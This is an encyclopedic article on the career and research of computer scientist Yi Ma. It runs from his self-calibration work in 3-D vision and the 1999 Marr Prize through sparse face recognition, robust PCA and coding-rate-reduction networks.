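# Yi Ma: career and scientific work from Berkeley to the University of Hong Kong

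## Doctoral work at Berkeley and the Marr Prize, 1995–2000

Yi Ma (马毅) is a computer scientist who works on 3-D computer vision (recovering three-dimensional shape from pictures) and the mathematics of simple structure in high-dimensional data. At the University of Hong Kong, he has directed the Musketeers Foundation Institute of Data Science since January 2023 and the School of Computing and Data Science since the university set it up in July 2024.

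Ma trained first as a control engineer. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Brief Biography of Professor Yi Ma*, he finished at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 1995 with a bachelor's degree in automation and a second degree in applied mathematics. He then went to the University of California at Berkeley, where he held a Regents Fellowship in his first year. *Curriculum Vitae of Yi Ma* lists three Berkeley degrees: a Master of Science in electrical engineering and computer sciences (1997), a Master of Arts in mathematics (2000) and a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences (2000). His dissertation is titled *A Differential Geometric Approach to Computer Vision and Its Applications in Control*, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Yi Ma* entry names S. Shankar Sastry as his advisor.

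Sastry received his doctorate from Berkeley in 1981 and had taught there since 1983. Before working on vision, he published on nonlinear and adaptive control, unmanned aircraft, multi-fingered robot hands and nonholonomic mechanics (the study of systems such as rolling wheels, where the constraints restrict velocity). Research on robot hands makes heavy use of rigid motions, each consisting of a rotation R followed by a translation T. These motions form a mathematical group, so two in succession make a third, and each has an inverse. A camera carried through a room also undergoes rigid motions.

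Most specialists of the 1990s analysed multiple photographs with projective geometry, which describes points, lines and their intersections but not distances. In a 1999 Stanford talk on joint work with Ma and Jana Košecká, *Multiview Geometry and Self Calibration Revisited*, Sastry proposed using differential geometry instead, to account for rigid motion and distance throughout. Researchers had separate constraints relating two, three or four pictures of the same point. Sastry, Ma and Košecká worked out the conditions on the camera's motion under which the three- and four-picture constraints follow from the two-picture ones. The talk also covered the question addressed in the work that won the Marr Prize.

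### Recovering a scene from uncalibrated pictures

Let X be a point in the world, given by three coordinates. A camera with rotation R and translation T sees that point at RX + T in its own frame of reference. The camera then turns this position into a pixel x, according to its internal settings K:

λx = K(RX + T)

Here x is the pixel's column and row with a 1 appended, and λ is the depth of the point. K is a triangular 3 × 3 matrix holding five numbers: the focal length in pixel widths, the focal length in pixel heights, a skew term for pixels that are not quite rectangular, and the column and row where the optical axis meets the image.

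Finding K is routine if somebody can photograph a checkerboard of known size, because X and x are then both available and the equations are linear in the remaining unknowns. Often this isn't possible, since the footage may be old or the camera may no longer be available. Self-calibration is the attempt to recover K, the motion and the scene together from the pixels x alone. Even when it succeeds, it leaves the coordinate frame and overall size undetermined, which is considered acceptable. A doll's house filmed up close, for example, gives the same pictures as a full-size house.

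Recovering the scene, camera motion and calibration in full requires varied motion, and real cameras seldom move that way. Cars keep to the road and tripods pan. The conditions for full recovery are, in Sastry's words, "very rarely satisfied in practice". In *Euclidean Reconstruction and Reprojection up to Subgroups*, Ma, Stefano Soatto, Košecká and Sastry (1999) asked what a sequence of images does determine when the motion does not meet them. The "subgroups" of the title are restricted families of motion in which any two motions combine to give another in the same family. For example, sliding and turning on a level floor twice is equivalent to a single slide and turn on that floor. For every motion that fails the conditions, the four gave explicit formulas for the remaining ambiguity in scene, motion and calibration, using ordinary matrix notation without tensors or complex projective geometry.

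### A camera that turns about one axis

Take a camera that turns only about its vertical axis. Let D = diag(1, s, 1), the matrix that multiplies heights by s and leaves the other two coordinates alone. A rotation about the vertical mixes only those other two, so the stretch can come before or after the turn with the same result: DR = RD. It follows that

K(RX + T) = KD⁻¹(R·DX + DT).

The true camera, with settings K, produces the same images of the true scene as a camera with settings KD⁻¹ would produce of a scene s times as tall, with the displacements stretched to match. Inspecting KD⁻¹ would not rule it out, because it is K with the second column divided by s, which describes a camera with the same image centre and a shorter vertical focal length.

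A camera with a focal length of 800 pixels in both directions and an image centre at (320, 240) maps the point (1, 2, 10) to pixel (400, 400). If the camera turns about 37 degrees (cosine 0.8, sine 0.6) around its vertical axis and shifts by T = (−5, 0, 0.6), the point's coordinates in the camera's frame become (1.8, 2, 8), and it lands on pixel (500, 440). Doubling the point's height, to (1, 4, 10), and halving the vertical focal length, to 400, gives the same two pixels. More photographs of this kind would not distinguish between the two scenes.

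Knowing that the camera has square pixels would distinguish the true scene from the doubled one, because the two focal lengths must then be equal, which forces s = 1. Tilting the camera would also distinguish them. After a tilt of about six degrees from the camera's first position, the point would appear on row 318 in the true scene and on row 355 in the doubled one.

### Two axes, and none

If the camera turns about two different axes, only overall size remains undetermined. A linear distortion D goes undetected exactly when DRD⁻¹ is a rotation for every turn R that the camera made. This is equivalent to the symmetric matrix S = DᵀD commuting with each R. If the camera turned about an axis u₁, by something other than a half or full turn, S must scale all directions perpendicular to u₁ by the same factor. The same holds for such a turn about a different axis u₂. The planes perpendicular to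 u₁ and u₂ share a line, so their scale factors must be equal. Together the planes span all of space, so S scales every direction equally.

Pure translation is the opposite extreme. With no rotation in the sequence there is nothing for S to commute with, and any invertible D will pass:

K(X + T) = KD⁻¹(DX + DT).

(If KD⁻¹ is not triangular, rotating the coordinate frame makes it so.) Three of D's nine entries amount to a harmless rotation and one to overall size, which leaves five. K also has five entries, so if a camera slides without turning, none of its settings can be determined from its images. Some of the scene's geometry can still be recovered, because any D preserves parallel lines and midpoints, but angles are lost.

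These counts agree with a table that the vision researcher Marc Pollefeys compiled for a tutorial the following year. For cameras with constant but unknown settings, *Critical motion sequences* (Pollefeys, 2000) gives five degrees of freedom for pure translation and one for planar motion. The one for planar motion is a scaling along the axis perpendicular to the plane.

His table also has entries that no linear stretch can explain. They arise because two pictures pin down less than one might hope. What point matches between two pictures determine is the fundamental matrix F, which sends each pixel in one picture to the line in the other where its partner must lie. Write T′ for KT and [T′]× for the matrix that takes the cross product with T′. Then

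F = [T′]× KRK⁻¹.

Because the cross product of T′ with itself is zero, adding T′vᵀ to KRK⁻¹ leaves F unchanged for any vector v. The three free components of v determine where the reconstruction places the plane at infinity, where parallel lines meet. With the wrong v, the rails of a straight railway converge in the reconstructed model. Varied motion removes this freedom, but some restricted motions leave part of it. When a camera circles an object on a turntable, for example, two parameters remain free: the component of v along the axis and the stretch along the axis.

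| Camera motion, with K constant and unknown | What the images leave open | Free parameters | New views that still come out right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | Affine distortion of the scene, and all of K | 5 | Any position, with the camera not turned |
| Movement in a plane, turning about the perpendicular | Stretch along the perpendicular, and the matching change in K | 1 | Any position, turned only about the same axis |
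| Turning about one fixed line | Stretch and projective warp along that line | 2 | Other positions on the same circle |
| Turning on the spot, about two or more axes | Depth; K itself is recoverable | 3 | Any turn on the spot |
| General motion | Overall size only | 0 | All |

In the fourth row, Pollefeys's count of three refers to the position of the plane at infinity. The ambiguity is actually greater, because images from a camera that stays in one place contain no information about depth, so each point could lie anywhere along its line of sight.

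### Drawing new views

The last column of the table reflects the second half of the prize paper, which covers the new viewpoints from which a distorted model of a scene can still be drawn correctly. Many people who reconstruct a scene aren't interested in its measurements. They want to draw it from viewpoints the camera never had, and a distorted model may be good enough for that.

Go back to the camera with the vertical axis. The software holds the stretched scene DX and the settings KD⁻¹, and somebody asks for a view with rotation R* and translation T*. The resulting picture is

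KD⁻¹(R*·DX + T*) = K(D⁻¹R*D·X + D⁻¹T*).

The real camera could take this picture of the real scene only if D⁻¹R*D is a rotation. Apart from half turns, this requires R* to be a rotation about the same vertical axis. A pan therefore produces a valid picture, but a view looking down from above matches no photograph of the actual scene.

Even a valid picture can depend on the unknown s. If T* includes a rise of one metre, the picture is a true view from a height of 1/s metres, which is not quite the spot the user chose. If T* is horizontal, D⁻¹T* equals T*, and s has no effect. Ma and his co-authors characterised the viewpoints that yield a valid Euclidean picture whatever the ambiguity, and those whose picture the ambiguity does not affect at all.

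The paper's novelty lies mostly in this part and in the explicit formulas. The troublesome motions were already known. Pollefeys credits Peter Sturm with a complete catalogue of them for constant camera settings, and Sturm had published on the subject in 1997. Pollefeys also cautions that any such list depends on what one assumes about the camera. Almost no motion causes trouble if all of K is known in advance, but every motion does if K is unconstrained. If everything in K is known except a focal length that may change from picture to picture, moving straight forward becomes a critical motion. Pure translation then leaves only one free parameter, because a scene twice as deep looks the same through a lens twice as long.

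### Calibration as the search for a metric

The algebra has a tidier geometric interpretation. A camera with unknown settings K looking at ordinary space is equivalent to a perfect camera looking at a distorted space whose points are KX. In that space, the usual inner product uᵀv gives wrong lengths and angles, and uᵀΩv, with Ω = K⁻ᵀK⁻¹, gives the right ones. Calibrating the camera means finding Ω, the metric of the space. The ambiguities in the table are the different metrics that all the observed motions would preserve, so a smaller subgroup of motions leaves more possible metrics.

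Sastry's talk used this idea to reinterpret Kruppa's equations, a classical tool of self-calibration. Write ω for KKᵀ, the inverse of Ω. Multiply F by ω on one side and by its own transpose on the other, and the rotation cancels:

FωFᵀ = [T′]× ω [T′]×ᵀ,

up to an unknown scale, since images determine F only up to scale. Now F comes from the pictures, T′ comes from F, and ω is the only serious unknown left. It looks like a recipe for calibration.

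In the year Ma graduated, Ma, Vidal and colleagues (2000) showed in *Kruppa Equation Revisited* that Kruppa's equations do not constrain the calibration enough, and gave a full account of what they miss. The missing part involves chirality, roughly the requirement that whatever the camera photographed was in front of it. This explained why the equations could fail to determine the calibration even when the motion satisfied the condition for a unique one.

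Work on these equations continues. In *Minimal Constraint Relaxation for Multiview Autocalibration*, Kosaka, Duff and Pajdla (2026) study the three-view case, which has more equations than unknowns. Carelessly dropping the extra equations gives unstable or inconsistent solutions, so they look for subsets that lead to geometrically valid solutions.

### The 1999 Marr Prize

The Marr Prize, named after the vision scientist David Marr, is the best-paper award of the biennial International Conference on Computer Vision. Committees appointed by the conference's program chairs choose the winners, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *ICCV Paper Awards* page. In 1999 the conference met at Kerkyra, on the Greek island of Corfu, and the committee gave two prizes, one to Ma, Soatto, Košecká and Sastry and the other to Kiriakos Kutulakos and Steven Seitz for *A Theory of Shape by Space Carving*.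 The *CVPR Best Paper Awards* list kept by Inria, the French computing institute, also includes two honourable mentions. Ma says there were more than 600 submissions.

Both winning papers asked what is consistent with a given set of photographs. Kutulakos and Seitz assumed calibrated cameras and considered the possible shapes, while Ma and his co-authors left the cameras uncalibrated and considered the possible scenes, motions and camera settings. Self-calibration was also a popular topic at the time. Pollefeys, Reinhard Koch and Luc Van Gool had won a Marr Prize at the previous conference for a method that allowed camera settings to change during the image sequence.

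### *An Invitation to 3-D Vision*

The four prize-winners later wrote a textbook together, *An Invitation to 3-D Vision*, which Springer published in its series on interdisciplinary applied mathematics. Ma's curriculum vitae gives the publication year as 2004, but his Hong Kong biography gives 2003, and a bibliography from the software company 3Dflow gives November 2003.

The book runs to 526 pages. Daniel Leitner, who reviewed it for *Simulation News Europe*, described its readers as senior undergraduates, beginning graduate students and researchers in computer vision, applied mathematics, computer graphics and robotics. It can serve this wide readership because it requires so little prior knowledge. It begins with rigid motion and linear algebra, then moves on to the geometry of two views and then of many. It treats the uncalibrated camera as a calibrated one in a distorted space, as the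 doctoral research had. Each chapter ends with exercises, some in programming.

The book also reflects Ma's background in control engineering. One of the case studies is about landing an unmanned aircraft by sight. Soatto shared that background, and wrote his doctoral thesis, *A geometric framework for dynamic vision* (1996), in the control and dynamical systems programme at Caltech. On the book's companion page, Ma and colleagues offer a set of lectures and free code for non-commercial use.

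Ma also developed the material in the classroom. The teaching record on his University of Hong Kong page lists a graduate course at the University of Illinois called "3-D Vision: A Multiple View Approach" in autumn 2002 and another with the book's title in autumn 2004. By then, his research was already moving from the geometry of images to the structure of data.

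## Illinois and Microsoft Research Asia, 2000–2014

Ma joined the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in 2000 as an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering and stayed on its faculty until 2011. He became an associate professor in 2006, according to ShanghaiTech University's *Great Vision on Board* (2014), which calls the post "vice professor", a literal translation of the Chinese title. He spent the autumn of 2006 on sabbatical at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing and the spring of 2007 as a visiting professor at Berkeley.

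In January 2009 he went back to Beijing to manage the laboratory's Visual Computing Group, which he ran until January 2014. His Illinois and Microsoft posts overlapped by about two years, and *Robust Principal Component Analysis* (Wright, Ganesh and colleagues, 2009) lists him under both institutions in May 2009. He was probably on leave from Illinois for much of that time, since the Microsoft job was on another continent. John Wright, who had worked with him as a student at Illinois, also belonged to the Beijing group. Their work there included recovering clean images and video from badly damaged data. According to his University of Hong Kong biography, Ma received a Gold Star Award from Microsoft in 2009 and a best-research-team award from the Beijing laboratory in 2012.

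Biographies of Ma disagree about the date of his CAREER award, the National Science Foundation's grant for junior faculty. His own gives 2003, while ShanghaiTech's and the University of Hong Kong's *Prof Yi MA* page give 2004. Wright, Yang and colleagues (2008) acknowledge the grant in a technical report as IIS-0347456. The foundation's grant numbers normally begin with the last two digits of the proposal year, so Ma may have applied in 2003 and started the grant in 2004. All three biographies date his Young Investigator award from the Office of Naval Research to 2005.

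The sources also differ on the 2004 European Conference on Computer Vision. The Hong Kong profile lists a best-paper award, but Ma's own biography lists only an honourable mention, shared with René Vidal. The honourable mention is more likely to be correct, because the profile also shortens the best *student* paper award that Ma and three students won at the 2009 Asian conference to a best-paper award.

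### Low-dimensional models

A greyscale photograph of 192 × 168 pixels can be treated as a point in a space of 32,256 dimensions, one for each pixel. Photographs of one face, taken from a fixed position under different lights, occupy very little of that space. Ronen Basri and David Jacobs had shown that such photographs of a convex, matte object lie close to a subspace of about nine dimensions. (A subspace is a line or plane through the origin, or the equivalent in more dimensions.) A low-dimensional model describes such data with only the few numbers needed to capture how they vary.

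Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to find a subspace, picks the one with the smallest total squared distance from the data. It works well when all the data lie near a single subspace and the errors are small. Ma spent most of this period working on data that violate one of those assumptions.

### Several subspaces at once

Suppose the data lie on two lines through the origin and nobody knows which point belongs to which line. PCA could find each line if the points were already grouped, and grouping them would be easy if the lines were known. The usual methods guess the lines, assign each point to the nearer one, refit the lines and repeat. A bad first guess can leave these methods stuck on a wrong answer.

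Vidal, Ma and Sastry (2012), in *Generalized Principal Component Analysis (GPCA)*, a paper that first appeared in a journal in 2005, avoid the guess by using algebra. Let the lines be y = 2x and y = −x. A point lies on one or the other exactly when

(2x − y)(x + y) = 2x² + xy − y² = 0.

Every point satisfies this one equation, whichever line it came from. If the lines are unknown, the equation still has the form c₁x² + c₂xy + c₃y² = 0. It is quadratic in the data but linear in the coefficients, so linear algebra can find them. The point (1, 2) gives c₁ + 2c₂ + 4c₃ = 0 and the point (1, −1) gives c₁ − c₂ + c₃ = 0. Up to scale, the only solution is (2, 1, −1), which gives the equation above.

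Differentiating the polynomial then separates the lines. Its gradient is (4x + y, x − 2y). At (1, 2) it equals (6, −3), which is perpendicular to the first line, and at (1, −1) it equals (3, 3), which is perpendicular to the second. One point on each line is therefore enough to recover both lines.

The same procedure works for subspaces of different dimensions. Vidal and his co-authors use the example of a vertical line and a horizontal plane in three dimensions, whose union satisfies two equations, x₁x₃ = 0 and x₂x₃ = 0. At a point on the line, the two gradients point in different directions, so two independent directions are perpendicular to the line and its dimension is 3 − 2 = 1. At a point on the plane, both gradients are vertical, so the plane's dimension is 3 − 1 = 2. To find a suitable point on each subspace, the algorithm picks the data point that best fits the polynomials, computes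 its subspace, divides the corresponding factor out of the polynomials and uses the remaining polynomials to pick the next point.

The three applied the method to a problem from Ma's earlier field, sorting tracked image points by the moving object they belong to. If the camera is far from the scene, the tracks of all the points on one rigid object lie in a subspace of at most four dimensions, so the tracks can be sorted by subspace. They also used the method to group photographs of faces and to divide video into scenes.

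In experiments on low-dimensional data, the method had about half the error of earlier algebraic ones. Using it as the starting point for the guess-and-refit methods improved their results by about 50 per cent compared with a random start. Its weakness is the number of coefficients that the data must determine. After the algorithm has projected the tracks down to five dimensions, each polynomial has 70 coefficients for four moving objects and 1,001 for ten.

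Vidal, Ma and Sastry later wrote a book on the subject, *Generalized Principal Component Analysis*, which Springer published in 2016 in the same series as *An Invitation to 3-D Vision*.

### Recognising damaged faces

Face recognition can also be treated as a question of which subspace a point belongs to, with one subspace per person. Real photographs complicate matters because sunglasses, scarves and shadows can change some pixels completely. Wright, Yang and colleagues, in *Robust Face Recognition via Sparse Representation*, published in February 2009 with Sastry and Ma among the authors, handled both the identity and the damage with one equation:

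y = Ax + e.

Here y is the new photograph, written as a column of pixel values. The columns of A are the training photographs of everybody in the database. The vector x holds the weight given to each training photograph, and e holds the error at each pixel. If the photograph shows person 12, then a mixture of person 12's training photographs should reproduce it, and the other weights should be zero. If sunglasses hide part of the face, e should be zero everywhere else. Both vectors are therefore sparse.

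The equation has more unknowns than pixels, so it has infinitely many solutions. Searching for the one with the fewest non-zero entries would take far too long. The method instead minimises the sum of the absolute values of all the entries in x and e, which a computer can do efficiently and which tends to produce zeros. For example, minimising the sum of absolute values for the single equation x₁ + 2x₂ = 2 gives (0, 1), which uses only one unknown, while minimising the sum of squares gives (0.4, 0.8), which uses both.

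Once it has x and e, the program subtracts e from the photograph and approximates the result using each person's weights in turn. It picks the person whose weights give the closest match.

The main test used the Extended Yale B database, which has photographs of 38 people under controlled lighting. The researchers trained on the two subsets with the mildest lighting and tested on a third, in which they replaced randomly chosen pixels or covered a block of the face. The table gives the percentage of faces identified correctly. *Sparsity and Robustness in Face Recognition* (Wright, Ganesh and colleagues, 2011) reports these figures alongside those for ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared error and has no separate term for damaged pixels.

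| Pixels damaged | Random pixels, sparse method | Random pixels, least squares | One block, sparse method | One block, least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 |
| 20% | 100 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 95.4 |
| 30% | 100 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 87.4 |
| 40% | 100 | 96.3 | 90.3 | 76.8 |
| 50% | 100 | 83.4 | 65.3 | 60.9 |
| 60% | 99.3 | 59.4 | – | – |
| 70% | 90.7 | 38.9 | – | – |
| 80% | 37.5 | 15.9 | – | – |

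The method had more difficulty with real disguises. On the AR database, it identified 87 per cent of people wearing sunglasses but only 59.5 per cent of those wearing scarves, which cover more than 40 per cent of the face. Dividing each photograph into regions raised the figures to 97.5 and 93.5 per cent, although Wright and his co-authors later called the choice of regions somewhat arbitrary.

The results on random damage were better than existing theory could explain. Guarantees for this kind of minimisation usually require the columns of the matrix to be quite different from one another, but photographs of faces are very similar. Wright and Ma (2008), in *Dense Error Correction via L1-Minimization*, showed that this similarity can help. They modelled the photographs as a tight bundle of random vectors around a common average. They proved that, for any fraction of damaged pixels below 100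 per cent, the method recovers a sufficiently sparse, non-negative x from almost any pattern of errors as the number of pixels grows. The proof applies to the random model, so the result is only suggestive for real faces.

### The dispute over sparsity

In 2011, Shi, Eriksson and colleagues at the University of Adelaide argued in *Is face recognition really a compressive sensing problem?* that the data did not support the assumption of sparsity on which the whole approach rested. They put 26 photographs of each of 100 people from the AR database into one matrix. If 13 photographs were enough to describe any picture of a person, the matrix should have had a rank of about 1,300, and its singular values (which measure how much of the data lies along each direction) should have dropped sharply at that point. They found no such drop. They also found that x became sparse only when they reduced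 each photograph to a few hundred measurements, and concluded that the reduction was causing the sparsity.

Their alternative was least squares. They split each person's AR photographs at random into training and test halves, so both halves could include sunglasses and scarves. Least squares identified 95.9 per cent of the test photographs correctly, against 93.1 per cent for the sparse method. It computed the weights more than 2,000 times faster, and was about 78 times faster when the time needed to compare identities was included. In a separate disguise test, they trained only on undisguised faces and added pictures of grey boxes to the database to stand in for the sunglasses and scarves. Least squares identified 78.5 per cent of the people in sunglasses, against 40.2 per cent for the sparse method.

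Wright, Ganesh, Yang, Zihan Zhou and Ma replied the same year. They pointed out that a matrix of everyone's photographs is a poor test of whether one person's photographs lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, especially when some of the photographs show people wearing scarves. When they analysed each person separately, left out the disguised photographs and corrected for shadows, the singular values fell quickly.

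Their objection to the disguise experiment was stronger. Shi and colleagues had given least squares all 19,800 pixels but had compressed each photograph to 300 random measurements for the sparse method. A solution to 300 equations found this way has at most 300 non-zero entries, and a scarf damages about 8,000 pixels, so the method could not have succeeded. When every method used full-resolution photographs, the sparse method identified 80 per cent of a mixed set of expressions and disguises, compared with 68.5 per cent for plain least squares and 77.8 per cent for the version with grey boxes. The version with grey boxes still did better on scarves in neutral light, with 76 per cent to the sparse method's 65.

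The reply was convincing about the sparsity of e but less so about that of x. The large gaps in the table come from treating damage as sparse, and least squares had no equally effective way to handle damage to random pixels. Without damage, both methods identified every face in the Yale test, so that result gave no reason to require sparse weights. Another objection raised in 2011 was that the accuracy came from describing each photograph with everybody's training images together, so that the candidates compete to explain it. If so, penalising the squares of the weights should do about as well on clean faces with a small fraction of the computation, and on the standard databases it did. The reply acknowledged that the penalty on x matters less, or not at all, when there are more pixels than training photographs.

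Neither side's methods coped well with scarves. The sparse method ignored the fact that a scarf covers a connected area, and the grey boxes used this fact only for shapes and positions chosen in advance. Zhou, Wagner and colleagues had already used it more generally in *Face Recognition With Contiguous Occlusion Using Markov Random Fields*, with a statistical model in which neighbouring pixels tend to be damaged or undamaged together. Their method identified at least 97 per cent of the AR faces with either disguise.

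Deep networks soon displaced all of these methods. The sparse method needs several well-aligned photographs of each person under different lights, and Wright and colleagues acknowledged that the model fails with only one. Their program also took more than four minutes per full-resolution photograph. A deep network learns from many photographs of other people how to convert a face into a short list of numbers that changes little with pose and lighting. It can then recognise a new person from a single picture by comparing lists. Facebook's DeepFace (2014) and Google's FaceNet (2015) did this with ordinary photographs from the web, without the controlled conditions of the Yale database.

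### Robust principal component analysis

The face method assumed that the training photographs were clean and only the new one was damaged. Often the whole dataset contains errors, and PCA copes badly with them: a single wildly wrong entry can throw off its answer by any amount. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, a collaboration between Ma, Wright and two Stanford researchers that the *Journal of the ACM* published in 2011, asked when the errors can be removed exactly. They wrote the data matrix as

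M = L + S,

where L has low rank, meaning that its columns lie in a subspace of few dimensions, and S is sparse. The entries of S can be as large as they like, and nobody knows where they are.

As with faces, searching directly for the lowest rank and the fewest errors is impractical. The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, so the four replaced it with their sum, known as the nuclear norm and written ‖L‖\*. They replaced the number of errors with the sum of their absolute values, ‖S‖₁. The problem becomes

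minimise ‖L‖\* + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = M.

This is a convex programme, so any local minimum is also a global one. The weight λ needs no tuning, because for an n × n matrix λ = 1/√n works for any L and S that meet the theorem's conditions.

Some matrices cannot be separated by any method. A matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere is both low-rank and sparse, so it could belong to either part. The theorem therefore requires the weight of L's singular vectors to be spread across many entries. Separation can also fail when the errors cluster. If they cancel the first column of L completely, that column cannot be recovered from M. To exclude this case, the theorem assumes that the errors fall at random positions, although their sizes and signs can be arbitrary.

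Under these conditions, the programme recovers L and S exactly, with a probability that approaches one as the matrix grows. The rank of L can be as high as a constant times n/(log n)², if its singular vectors are well spread. The errors can affect a fixed fraction of the entries, though the theorem gives no value for that fraction. Earlier work by Venkat Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not assume randomness, but for matrices of this kind it guaranteed recovery only if the fraction of bad entries shrank towards zero as the matrix grew. In one simulation, Candès and his co-authors corrupted 900,000 of the nine million entries in a matrix of rank 150, and recovered it to within a few parts per million in just over three minutes.

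Their algorithm updates L and S in turn. To update L, it subtracts the current S from M and reduces every singular value of the result by a fixed amount, setting any that would become negative to zero. To update S, it subtracts the new L from M and shrinks the individual entries in the same way. After each round it adds the remaining mismatch to a running correction, and it stops when L + S is almost equal to M.

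The researchers tested the separation on surveillance video. They took 200 frames from an airport camera, each with 25,344 pixels, and made each frame a column of M. The background hardly changes between frames, so its columns are nearly identical and form a low-rank matrix. People walking past cover a small part of each frame, so they end up in S. The program separated the hall from the moving pedestrians in about 43 minutes on a desktop computer, without any information about what a person looks like. One person who stood still throughout the clip stayed in the background.

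Candès and his co-authors noted that the theorem does not guarantee this result, because a pedestrian is a connected patch of pixels and not a random scatter. The same caution applies to their other example, in which the programme removed shadows and bright reflections from photographs of faces. Wright and colleagues used that technique in their reply to the Adelaide group to show how simple one person's photographs are once the shadows are removed.

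Real measurements also contain small errors everywhere, which the equation M = L + S leaves out. In *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* (2010), Zhou, Li, Ma and colleagues added a third term for this noise and relaxed the constraint to match. The estimate of L is no longer exact, but its error is at most proportional to the noise, even when a fixed fraction of the entries are grossly wrong. By the time Ma left Microsoft, other researchers had extended the method to errors that come in groups and to data available only through compressed measurements (*Low-Rank Modeling and Its Applications in Image Analysis*, 2014).

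## ShanghaiTech and the return to Berkeley, 2014–2022

Ma moved to Shanghai in early 2014 to join ShanghaiTech University's School of Information Science and Technology as a full-time professor and lead research in computer vision. The university announced his appointment in March, though his University of Hong Kong biography dates the move to February. The school had started the year before. The University of Hong Kong's *Professional Services of Professor Yi Ma* lists him on the school's faculty search committee from spring 2013, when he still worked for Microsoft.

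ShanghaiTech University names Cher Wang as the school's founding dean. Ma became executive dean in autumn 2014, according to his list of services. ShanghaiTech used that title for him in its report on a visit by the deputy director of the Shanghai Museum, and Zheng (2016) used it that November in *Prof. Ma Yi Ranks Among World's Most Cited Researchers*. The same list gives spring 2017 as the end of his deanship, but Ma stayed at ShanghaiTech until November, so he probably gave up the post a few months before he left.

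He also chaired the school's academic committee and, from 2015, the university's, and ran the school's summer symposium for three years. The first, in 2015, drew more than 1,000 people and included tutorials on sparse representation and on deep learning for face recognition (ShanghaiTech University, *ShanghaiTech Symposium on Data Science 2015*, 2015). Sastry, his doctoral advisor, gave a keynote in 2016. The 2017 theme was artificial intelligence, and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, argued that machines needed to learn more from observation and less from human labels (ShanghaiTech University, 2017).

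Ma took on several company roles in these years, and only the one at Cheetah Mobile clearly continues. In 2016 he co-founded DGene, first called Plex-VR, which records scenes in 3-D with arrays of cameras. CompassList's *Yu Jingyi* lists his ShanghaiTech colleague Jingyi Yu as DGene's chief executive. Ma advised ByteDance's research laboratory in Silicon Valley from 2017 to 2020. In June 2018 he joined the technical advisory board of Malong Technologies, a computer vision company in Shenzhen, and his biography gives no end date for that role. Cheetah Mobile, a Beijing app company, appointed him an independent director in March 2018, and the investment site Zonebourse still listed him in that post in an entry with figures from August 2026.

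### Berkeley and the question of deep networks

In January 2018 Ma joined the electrical engineering and computer sciences faculty at Berkeley, where he had earned his doctorate. He also joined the steering committee of the university's AI research laboratory.

Deep networks had by then overtaken the face recognition methods he had developed at Illinois. A deep network passes its input through many layers, each of which multiplies what it receives by a matrix of adjustable numbers and applies a simple non-linear function. Engineers had found the best arrangements of layers mostly by trial and error. In the sparse and low-rank methods, every step of the program is there to improve a stated objective. Ma and his students tried to justify deep networks in the same way, by choosing an objective first and deriving the layers from it. They call the result a white-box network.

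Karol Gregor and LeCun had already turned the steps of an algorithm into layers in 2010, for sparse coding, the problem of describing a signal with a few entries from a dictionary. They had a specific problem to solve, whereas Ma needed an objective that would describe what a network does when it learns to classify.

### Coding rate reduction

The objective he chose came from his work at Illinois. In 2007 Ma, Harm Derksen, Wei Hong and John Wright had sorted data by looking for the grouping that takes the fewest bits to store. *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations via the Principle of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction*, by Yaodong Yu, Kwan Ho Ryan Chan and colleagues (2020), turned this measure into an objective for training networks.

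Suppose a network converts n inputs into n vectors with d coordinates each. These vectors, called features, are the columns of a matrix Z. The average cost of storing one of them to within an error of ε is roughly

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/nε²) ZZᵀ).

The determinant grows when the vectors spread out over more directions, so varied features cost more than similar ones. If the inputs belong to known classes, one can also store each class separately, with a code suited to that class. Let class j contain nⱼ vectors, the columns of Zⱼ. The average cost is then

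Rc(Z) = Σⱼ (nⱼ/2n) log det(I + (d/nⱼε²) ZⱼZⱼᵀ).

The coding rate reduction is the difference ΔR = R(Z) − Rc(Z). It is large when the features as a whole are spread out but each class is compact.

Take four unit vectors in the plane, in two classes of two, with ε² = 0.5. Here d = 2 and n = 4, so d/nε² = 1. If both vectors in the first class are (1, 0) and both in the second are (0, 1), then ZZᵀ is twice the identity matrix and R = ½ log(3 × 3) ≈ 1.099, using natural logarithms. Within a class, d/nⱼε² = 2 and the determinant is 5, so Rc = ¼ log 5 + ¼ log 5 ≈ 0.805. The saving is 0.294. Other arrangements save less:

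| Arrangement of the two classes | R | Rc | ΔR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions | 1.099 | 0.805 | 0.294 |
| Directions about 53 degrees apart | 1.011 | 0.805 | 0.207 |
| The same direction | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Each class has one vector in each of two perpendicular directions | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0 |

The vectors must have a fixed length, because otherwise a network could increase ΔR simply by making all of them longer.

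With more dimensions, the best arrangement puts the classes in perpendicular subspaces and spreads each class within its own subspace. Yu and his co-authors proved this under conditions on the error ε and the number of dimensions. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, rewards only correct labels, and networks trained on it for long enough tend to squeeze each class towards a single point. Rate reduction instead preserves variation within a class, such as the different poses of a dog.

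Rate reduction also proved less sensitive to wrong labels than cross-entropy. When the researchers randomly replaced half the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained with rate reduction classified about 84 per cent of test images correctly, against about 60 per cent with cross-entropy. Both runs used a standard network, so the experiment supported rate reduction as a training objective but did not explain why the network had the layers it did.

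### ReduNet

Chan, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *ReduNet*, derived the layers as well. Their method starts with the data and repeatedly moves every vector a short way in the direction that increases ΔR fastest. Each move is one layer. Differentiating R and Rc gives the update for a vector z in class j:

z⁺ = z + η(Ez − (nⱼ/n)Cⱼz), rescaled to unit length,

where η is the size of the step and

E = a(I + aZZᵀ)⁻¹, with a = d/nε²,

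Cⱼ = aⱼ(I + aⱼZⱼZⱼᵀ)⁻¹, with aⱼ = d/nⱼε².

The matrix E has its largest effect in directions where the data are sparse, so adding Ez spreads the features out. Cⱼ has its largest effect in directions where the data from class j are sparse, so subtracting Cⱼz pulls the vector back towards the rest of its class.

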